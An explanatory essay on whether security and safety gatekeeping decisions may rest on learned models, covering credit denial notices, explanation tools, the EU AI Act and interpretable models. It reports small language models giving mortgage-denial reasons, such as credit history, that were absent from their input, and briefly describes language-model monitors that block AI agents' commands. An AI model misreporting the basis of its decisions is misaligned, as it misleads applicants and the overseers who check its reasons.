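# Should some security and safety decisions be barred from relying on learned models?

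## What a bar on learned models would forbid

A gatekeeping decision lets a person, an action or a process through, or stops it. A bank grants or refuses a loan, and a border officer admits a traveller or turns them back. A safety relay lets a press keep running or cuts its power, and a program that monitors an AI agent allows or blocks the agent's next command. People long made such decisions by their own judgment or by hand-written rules, which set out conditions and consequences in advance ("refuse anyone under 18"). Many of these decisions now rely on a learned model, which is a decision procedure that an algorithm has fitted to data rather than one a person wrote.

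A bar is a binding limit on how far a decision may rest on a learned model, from a duty to give reasons to outright prohibition. People who argue for limits want to restrict different things. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts and hospitals to replace models that no human can follow with simpler ones, which may still be learned. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, object to one technology in one setting. Their joint guidance for the computers that run dams, factories and water plants warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A strict ban on learned models would forbid even a learned rule short enough to fit on an index card, which Rudin would accept.

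### The parts of a gate

In a loan application, for example, the inputs are the applicant's income, debts and missed payments. Some procedure turns them into a score, such as an estimated chance of default. The bank compares the score with a threshold, and the result triggers an action, here a refusal. The bank then notifies the applicant, and US credit law requires the notice to include reasons. The applicant may be able to appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision.

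A learned model usually supplies only the score. People pick the threshold, and so decide how many good customers the bank will turn away to avoid one bad one. A bar could therefore forbid the learned score altogether, or allow it but require a person to agree before it leads to a refusal.

A gate can also fail in parts that involve no learned model. In their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe software that decided who qualified for a state-funded caregiver. In a field about foot problems, an assessor entered "none" for an amputee who had no feet. The steps after a decision can fail too. In *Mohamed v. Holder et al*, a challenge to the US government's no-fly list, the court wanted a record that would let it check separately whether Mohamed had received notice of being on the list, whether the government had disclosed the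 specific criteria and facts it relied on, and whether the disclosure gave a reasonable opportunity to rebut them. Those questions arise whether an official or an algorithm chose the name. Courts had already found that an earlier version of the government's complaints procedure violated due process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*.

### Authorship, change and legibility

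People debating learned models tend to conflate three questions: who wrote the criteria, whether the criteria change during use, and whether the people affected can read them.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation. Software can carry out rules that people have already written, as when a benefits agency codes its eligibility policy. An algorithm can learn to imitate past human judgments, such as teachers' essay grades. Or it can search records for whatever predicts an outcome, such as loan default, and turn the pattern into a rule. People write the whole rule only in the first form, though in the third they still choose the outcome to predict and often the candidate factors. A loan officer could apply the resulting rule by hand, without a computer.

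A self-learning system keeps changing its criteria while in use, unlike a frozen model, which stops learning before anyone uses it. The same application may therefore pass in March and fail in June without anybody having decided that it should. Hand-written rules change too, but only when somebody amends them, and the amendment can be identified afterwards.

A procedure is legible if the people who must check or contest a decision can read it and apply it by hand. Rudin identifies two reasons a procedure may not be legible, which are that it is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing a secret procedure makes it legible only if it is also simple enough to understand.

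The industry body Leaseurope wants EU law to treat logistic regression as a "traditional rule-based" model because it is deterministic and interpretable and does not change once in use. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An algorithm picks the weights that best fit past cases, so a model can have all three properties Leaseurope lists and still be learned from data.

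### Five hard cases

| Gate | Source of the criteria | Change in use | Legible to those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly list | People | Only when officials amend them | No, secret |
| Points scorecard with fitted weights | Algorithm | Frozen | Yes |
| Proprietary questionnaire score | Experts, by Rudin's account | Only when the vendor revises it | No, secret |
| Large neural network | Algorithm | Frozen or self-learning | No, too complex |
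| Language model applying a written policy | People wrote the policy, an algorithm fitted the model | Usually frozen, but answers can vary | The policy yes, its application no |

The US no-fly list is based on hand-written criteria. The leaked rulebook, *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (The Intercept, 2013), has a chapter on the "reasonable suspicion" standard and another on the criteria for the list. The Intercept reported that defence, intelligence and police officials wrote it in secret and filled it with exceptions to its own rules. The government fought disclosure on national security grounds even though the document was unclassified. Even after the leak, a listed person cannot check how officials applied the criteria. PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), from an official US watchdog, notes that people who contest their placement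 lack access to the classified information behind it.

A scorecard is a short table of points per factor, which the user adds up and compares with a pass mark. Rudin prints one with five factors, each worth plus or minus one point, that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. The RiskSLIM algorithm chose both the factors and the points. Another algorithm, CORELS, produced a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. The list looks like a detective's rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

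share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule gets in only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The fitting itself keeps the model short enough to read. For comparison, Rudin mentions a hand-made scorecard from 1928 that raised a prisoner's predicted risk for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". People wrote it, anyone could read it, and it was awful.

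The proprietary questionnaire score is COMPAS, which US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. Rudin describes it as designed by experts without standard machine learning, and infers from its documentation that people could read the model if the vendor published it. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because the model is secret. If Rudin is right, a ban on learned models would allow COMPAS but forbid the three-rule list.

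Publishing a large neural network would not help applicants, because they could not work out how it reaches a decision from its many layers of fitted weights. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's health. Nobody wrote that criterion, and freezing the network would have preserved the criterion without revealing it.

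The language model is the most awkward of the five. Suppose an operator writes the policy "block any command that deletes files outside the project folder" and tells a model to enforce it. Some monitors of AI agents work this way. Anyone can read the policy, but the model's learned weights determine what counts as a breach. If swapping the model changes the verdicts while the policy stays the same, part of the criteria was in the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so even one whose weights are fixed may answer the same request differently on two occasions. A bar that required only "written rules" would allow this gate, although a bar on learned decision procedures would forbid it.

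Hand-written rules can also become unreadable when there are too many of them. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and a policy manual with two thousand conditions far exceeds that, even if each line is plain. Turning the manual into code adds another place where errors can go unnoticed. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on faulty software, the Horizon system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that such dangers do not originate in machine learning.

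### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has to distinguish AI from ordinary software because its duties apply only to AI. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the definition.

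The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish software that only executes human-written rules from software that reasons from them. The first kind falls outside the definition. Examples are a database query for last month's buyers of a product and a chess program that applies preset heuristics. Early medical expert systems fall within the definition, although doctors supplied all their knowledge, because the software derives conclusions by reasoning from the encoded rules. Self-learning is optional, so freezing a model does not take it outside the EU AI Act.

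The main dispute was over fitted scorecards. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a disagreement between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring delayed the guidelines. The resulting text excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) thought this could free many credit-scoring systems from the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression that decides about people remains covered by the Act. ICCL's reading is stronger, at least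 on the recital's wording, because people do not "solely" define a rule whose weights came from a fitting algorithm.

Still, the matter is open. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a workshop paper of August 2026, Villalobos-Quesada applied the definition to SPIDeRR, a frozen logistic regression that estimates the chance of rheumatic disease from a questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, an algorithm fitted the weights, and a person could in principle do the calculation by hand. The system inferred during development but barely infers in use, and Villalobos-Quesada could not say conclusively whether the Act covers it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not settle the question. It refers readers back to the 2025 document, and neither text binds the Court of Justice. Villalobos-Quesada also points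 out that transparency is not a criterion in Article 3(1). A bar that used this definition would cover neural networks but not secret rulebooks.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

Comparing gates of any kind takes three numbers. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that the gate stops. The false negative rate, m, is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are in fact dangerous. Together they give the share of blocks that are correct:

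correct share = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator counts the dangerous cases the gate stops, and the denominator counts all the cases it stops. Suppose a gate with a false positive rate (f) of 1% and a miss rate (m) of 10% screens a million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It stops 900 dangerous cases and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of its blocks are correct. If the base rate were 10%, about 91% of the same gate's blocks would be correct. For half its blocks to be correct at the original base rate, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a gate that stopped nothing would be 99.9% accurate at the original base rate.

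The formula applies no matter who wrote the criteria, but using it requires knowing which cases were dangerous, and often nobody does. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Police data record arrests, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note are a poor proxy for crimes.

### The argument for a bar

The case for a bar runs as follows.

1. An operator owes the people a gate stops the real reasons for the decision, and cannot give real reasons for the output of a learned model.
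2. Hand-written rules are about as accurate as learned models, or lose so little accuracy that other benefits outweigh the loss.
3. People must be able to contest a decision against them, and nobody can contest criteria that nobody can read.
4. Someone with authority must fix the criteria before the case arises, whereas a learned model takes its criteria from data and may go on changing them.
5. Where a mistake can kill or do lasting damage, the operator must prove before use that the gate works, and the available methods of proof succeed for written logic and fail for learned models.
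6. Therefore operators should not rely on learned models for high-stakes gatekeeping decisions.

The premises matter more for some decisions than for others. The need for reasons doesn't apply to a decision that controls a press, and the risk of death seldom applies to a refused loan. The premise about accuracy doesn't justify a bar by itself, but it removes the most obvious objection to one.

The argument also has a gap, because the premises about reasons and contest concern whether people can see and understand the criteria, while the conclusion bars criteria that were learned. Someone who accepts those premises has equal grounds to reject the neural network, COMPAS and the secret watchlist criteria, but no grounds to reject the five-factor scorecard. A frozen scorecard that its operator publishes in advance arguably meets the demand for fixed criteria too, unless "fix" means that a person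 must have chosen the weights. How hard a gate is to prove safe probably depends at least as much on its size as on whether a person wrote it or it was learned.

To justify barring all learned models, a defender has to show either that the ones used in real decisions are nearly always illegible, or that fitted criteria are objectionable even when everyone can read them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make a point that could support the second claim. When people write rules, they argue about which factors should count and how much. When an algorithm fits the rules, people argue largely about which outcome to predict, and the algorithm chooses the weights that predict it best. A published scorecard can show an applicant that some factor lowers their score by two points, but the only justification for that weight is that it predicted default among earlier applicants.

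## The duty to state reasons, as credit law applies it

A lender in the United States that refuses an applicant must disclose which factors led to the refusal, but it does not have to justify the weight it gave each one. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that Congress added the duty in 1976, both to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help refused applicants learn where they fell short and catch errors in their records.

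### What a denial notice must contain

Regulation B turns ECOA into detailed rules, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on applying them. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit or takes other adverse action, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

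Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may list only factors that the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

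The comment sets strict rules for which factors the notice must list, but few other requirements. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The notice must list every principal reason, even one whose connection with repaying debts is unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile".

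A lender that refuses someone because of late payments in a credit report must list the late payments, since citing the report is not enough. If bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must list bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the officer's review.

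### Two lawful ways to pick the reasons

The comment describes two methods for picking reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either.

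Suppose the pass mark is 160 and an applicant scores 105.

| Factor | Applicant | Near-pass average | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Card use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Account age | 30 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 10 |

The top reason is payment history when the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, and card use when it compares the applicant with everybody. On a notice with three reasons, the third also changes, from length of residence to account age. The lender could lawfully send either notice.

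Nothing in this example is opaque. The applicant could check every number by hand, and a committee could have chosen the points without looking at any data. But "why was I refused?" is short for "why was I refused when those people weren't?", and the answer depends on who those people are. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a comparison close to the pass mark better serves the purposes of the notice, since the applicant wants to know what kept them from qualifying. That seems right, but their argument is about which question to answer, and lenders would still have to choose one if they gave up learned models.

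### Why interacting factors have no unique share

In a scorecard, the points for card use do not depend on payment history. Each factor has its own shortfall, and the shortfalls add up to the total gap of 57 points against the near-pass group. Learned models often pick up interactions between factors. For instance, heavy card use might be a warning sign only in someone with a short credit history.

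In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the model's score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher score is worse. Relative to an approved applicant's score, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 when they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. An applicant with all four therefore scores 9.5 higher than the approved applicant.

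To divide up the 4, one can turn the approved applicant's record into the refused applicant's record one factor at a time. If the credit history changes first, it adds nothing, and card use then adds 4. If card use changes first, the credit history gets the whole 4. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, averages over all the orders:

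φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(j) is the share of factor j, n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out j. The model's score is v(S) when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and all others have the approved applicant's. The second bracket is what j adds to the score when it joins S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. Card use comes before credit history in half of all orders, so credit history gets half of 4. Both interacting factors get 2, and the four shares add up to 9.5.

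A notice with two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had misreported the card balance, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both would rank as having no effect.

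Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons on denial notices, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their procedure first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, then compares the applicant with an approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues accept the rationale that dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but they find nothing in Regulation B that equates the largest share with the principal reason.

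The choice of comparison group can also change the leading reason for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records so they would know each applicant's true risk. They fitted a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and computed Shapley shares for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model's trees treated as most similar. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Keeping the random group but replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. The model was accurate in this simulation, so a worse one could change more reasons.

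One of their applicants had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments were the leading reason by a wide margin, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Card use became the leading reason when the comparison was with the similar group, whose members all had late payments too. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the difference between the two results was unusually large.

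The same case shows a problem with letting lenders omit how a factor counted. In the comparison with the random group, the age of the credit file was the second-largest factor against the applicant, although their oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation includes an interaction that makes a young file less risky for heavy card users, so this applicant's long history counted against them. A lender could put "length of credit history" on the notice, and nearly every reader would take it to mean "too short". The omission does little harm on a typical scorecard, where the direction is obvious, but in a model with interactions the direction can differ from one applicant to the next.

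### What the commercial tools can do

Lenders that use complex models buy or build tools to identify the reasons for a denial. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), produced with the nonprofit FinRegLab, reports the fullest public test of these tools. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre. The researchers trained models on real US credit records, and seven vendors ran their tools on those same models. Six of the vendors took part in the tests on denial notices, where the researchers also tested several open-source tools.

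The models ranged from a logistic regression with just over forty inputs to a boosted-tree model and a neural network with hundreds. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, a tool had to list the four inputs that did most to cause the refusal. Most tools used SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values. Others used LIME, which fits a simple model, usually linear, to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the applicant's.

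Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's output, so Blattner and Spiess tested fidelity indirectly. They looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four listed inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. They also improved the four inputs and counted how many refusals turned into approvals. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs picked at random.

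| How the tool chose four inputs | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest push towards default | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools still performed well on complex models, while LIME did little better there than picking at random. Small choices made a large difference. Some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP value, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant. With one of those tools, the complex models approved 24% of the lookalikes.

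Passing the lookalike test does not prove that a tool meets the legal standard. People who match on four inputs also tend to match on related ones, so a tool could pass by listing a stand-in for the input that the model used. Blattner and Spiess checked for this by improving the inputs most closely correlated with the listed ones instead. For the best SHAP tools, the listed inputs always had the larger effect. But improving all four listed inputs reversed only about one refusal in eight. When hundreds of inputs each have a small effect, the four "principal" ones may explain only a modest part of the decision.

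The tools also gave different reasons. On average, two of the better SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four inputs on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Two LIME tools shared 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models. An applicant could send the same application to two lenders that used the same model but different SHAP tools, and about half the reasons would differ. Some of the differences were in fine detail, such as whether to list 30-day or 60-day late payments. Sorting the inputs into 14 broad types raised the better tools' overlap on complex models from 1.8 to 2.25.

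In a further test of usability, which went beyond what the law requires, the vendors had to propose changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. On the logistic regression, the proposals worked for 80% of applicants and involved 8 changes on average. On the boosted-tree model they worked for 36%, with an average of 62 changes, and on the large neural network for 27%, with 137. One tool reached 98% on the boosted trees by proposing an average of 235 changes per person, too many for anyone to follow. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the inputs cited as reasons for the refusal.

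Blattner and Spiess warn against treating these results as an argument against complex models. They attribute the difficulty to the many interdependent causes in the world, and note that a simple model leaves out many of the ways a person could become creditworthy. This is only partly convincing, because an applicant refused by a simple model can at least learn what would change that lender's decision, even if the model represents their finances crudely. The sample does make the task look harder than it often is, because many of the 3,000 were far from the approval threshold. The study also does not cover the last step, in which lenders translate inputs into the wording on the notice, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask some input names.

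### Disagreement about what counts as faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular case. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when only the factors listed in the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those factors are removed.

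Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in the earlier example, where the gap is 9.5. If a notice lists late payments and inquiries, keeping only those two factors preserves 5.5 of the gap, and removing them takes away 5.5. If it lists late payments and card use instead, keeping only those preserves just 3, because card use has no effect without the short credit history, but removing them takes away 7. The first notice is therefore better on sufficiency, and the second is better on comprehensiveness.

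Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. "These were the reasons" can mean that the listed factors were enough to produce the score, or that the score depended on them. Someone, who could be a regulator, has to decide which meaning applies in a denial notice. The official comment already settles a similar question by allowing lenders to choose between two comparison groups. Until a regulator decides, a lender's report that its explanations passed one faithfulness test gives little indication of whether they would have passed another.

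### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce a decision and a list of reasons in the same reply, with no separate tool, but the reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application came in two versions with the same finances. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative income. The models approved or denied each application and chose reasons from nine standard codes.

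Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model tuned for finance, cited credit history as a reason for denying applications even though the prompts contained no information about it. When the model denied both versions of an application from a Black neighbourhood in Georgia, it cited credit history in 52.6% of the denials for the original version and 45.9% for the white version. A lender that copied this reason onto a notice would break the rule on factors actually considered, since the model had no credit history to consider.

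Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York it chose "other" in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched white neighbourhoods. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Regulation B requires specific reasons and that an unexplained "other" comes close to violating it. Of 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group, 20 had significantly more "other" reasons for the minority neighbourhood. That number rose to 35 when the prompt asked for unbiased decisions that comply with ECOA.

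The models' reasons also overlapped poorly with those of the real lenders, but this is weaker evidence because the lenders had seen information that the prompts lacked, and a different reason isn't always false. The models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and most had not been trained on the prompt format the researchers used. A frontier model might do much better, but a lender would still need some way to check its reasons. Comparing them with the file would catch only the crudest errors. It would expose "credit history" here, which is not in the file, but it would miss a factor that is in the file and played no part in the decision.

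### The law after the withdrawn guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty to state reasons applies in full to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to accurately identify why they refused credit. The circular also reminded lenders to validate any after-the-fact method they use to explain a complex model, though according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), it set no threshold for accuracy. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample notices.

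The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments remain in effect, and the comments contain no exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an explicit reminder to test their explanation tools, and must infer that duty from the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the factors.

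A CFPB rule issued in April 2026 changed a different part of Regulation B by removing the "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing a business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Since July 21, 2026, a discrimination claim under the regulation has required proof of intent, for example that a lender chose a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, from the law firm Cooley, notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow claims based on effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), lists denial notices among the provisions the rule did not change and mentions a pending lawsuit to overturn the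 rule.

The change makes accurate reasons more important. A learned model can use a stand-in for race without anybody intending it. The effects test let people challenge such a model based on its results, even if they didn't know how it worked. Without that test, an odd factor on a denial notice may be the first sign an applicant gets that the model uses a stand-in.

### From a duty to give reasons to a bar

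Operators can give real reasons for the output of some learned models. With a learned scorecard, a lender can read from the table where an applicant fell short. With an opaque model, it depends on whether the lender can accurately identify the factors behind the output.

Lenders and vendors can reasonably reply that Regulation B requires them to disclose the factors, not the workings of the model, and lets lenders choose their method. Lenders already lose some detail when they group the inputs of simple regressions into broad "reason codes". The best tools find influential inputs in complex models, and FinRegLab argues that careful grouping could make the resulting notices more consistent and informative. Lenders can also constrain a model during training, for instance by ensuring that a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk, which would prevent the misleading notice in the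 simulated case. The comment also allows refusals by loan officers, who must list the factors they reviewed, even though nobody can inspect an officer's reasoning to confirm the list.

This reply defeats the case for a blanket ban, but it relies on the performance of the best tools, and Regulation B does not require lenders to use those. An applicant who reads "credit history" on a notice cannot tell whether that reason came from a well-tested SHAP tool or from a LIME tool that barely beat chance. A lender whose methods produce different reasons can pick the least awkward one. Rudin rejects after-the-fact explanation altogether for high-stakes decisions, but one can want some proof that the tool works without going that far.

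Interactions between variables are harder to fix. FinRegLab imagines a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. Listing late payments and loan balance as separate reasons would not show that the combination mattered. Listing the combination might lead someone to pay down the mortgage while falling behind on other loans. Current techniques also cannot directly identify individual interactions in more complex models.

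The duty therefore supports a conditional bar, under which a lender may not use a model unless the lender can identify the principal reasons for a decision and show that its method of identifying them works. On the evidence so far, that would exclude complex models paired with LIME, and small language models that supply their own reasons. It would probably allow a boosted-tree model with grouped factors, a fixed comparison group and a tested SHAP tool. To enforce the bar, a regulator would have to be willing to specify the test a method must pass.

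The duty does not support barring criteria fitted to data when everyone can read them. The comment on the age of the applicant's car implies that lenders may refuse people over factors whose connection with repayment is unclear, as long as they state those factors as the reasons. Anyone who thinks applicants deserve a justification for the criteria wants more than US credit law has ever required.

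## Whether giving up learned models costs accuracy

A lender that cannot identify the reasons behind a complex model's output could switch to a model simple enough for people to understand. The usual objection is that the simple model would make more mistakes, so the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Whether it would depends heavily on the data and on how much effort goes into building it.

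### Rudin's argument

Rudin starts by arguing that if an after-the-fact explanation matched a model perfectly, the operator could discard the model and use the explanation. An imperfect explanation, such as one that agrees with the model in 90% of cases, is wrong in the rest, and the reader can't tell which those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may use different factors. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule that uses race could imitate the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model doesn't use race.

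This objection is strong against explanations presented as substitutes for the whole model, but weaker against a denial notice, which only has to list the principal factors. In FinRegLab's tests, the best tools did a fair job of identifying those factors.

Rudin also argues that people assume interpretable models are less accurate but seldom show it. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns record things people understand, such as age or debt. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were sparse. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application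 that needed a fully opaque model, but this is one researcher's experience rather than a survey.

Rudin derives a possible mandate from these premises that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger version must define how small a difference counts as equal, because almost any two models will differ slightly in performance on a large enough test set.

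### Why many models fit the same data

Let F be a class of candidate models, L(f) the error rate of model f, and f* the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model that does almost as well:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. The name "Rashomon set" comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

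When this ratio is large, the set probably also contains a simple model. Suppose 1% of all candidates are nearly as good as the best, and 500 candidates are short enough to read. If those 500 were random draws from F, the chance that none of them was in the set would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Short models aren't random draws, so this is only an intuition. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which one can prove that the set contains a simpler model before searching for it.

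*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Rudin co-wrote, explains why the ratio is often large in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. Data in these fields are noisy. Two defendants with the same age, charge and record may behave differently, and no model limited to those facts can tell them apart. Complex models then fit chance patterns in the sample and perform poorly on new data. Analysts who notice this turn to simpler classes of model, in which near-best models make up a larger share of the class.

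This explanation does not extend to tasks where the input nearly determines the answer, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a dog. Those tasks have little noise, so noise is no reason to expect a short rule to do well on them.

Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, and Semenova and colleagues expect the disagreement to grow with noise. Two banks could have the same error rate but refuse different people, so neither could tell a particular applicant that accuracy required the refusal.

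### Predicting rearrest in Florida

The best-known evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list of ages and prior offences. They used records of 6,907 people with COMPAS scores, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

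CORELS also produces a certificate that no other list made from its candidate rules strikes a better balance between training error and length. It can do this without trying every list because it calculates the best result that any completion of an unfinished list could achieve, and discards the list if that is worse than the best result found so far. The certificate does not rule out a better model of another kind. But Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS was as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on both the Florida data and New York police records of whether a search turned up a weapon.

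The rules varied slightly with the sample. In some of the ten runs, the algorithm added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, and in others it did not. Because the lists are themselves learned, their accuracy supports requiring legible models but not banning learned ones. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists don't account for how much harm different mistakes do.

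If people built COMPAS by hand, as Rudin believes, the tie is some evidence that hand-built criteria can be as accurate as learned ones.

COMPAS may not be very complex either. Rudin counts more than 130 factors and calculates that if clerks mistyped 1% of them, over half of all surveys would contain an error. But equivant, which sells COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses six inputs and that the other questions assess what help a person needs. With six inputs, the same rate of typing errors would affect about 6% of scores. If equivant is right, the Florida result compares two short models and is weak evidence about what complexity adds.

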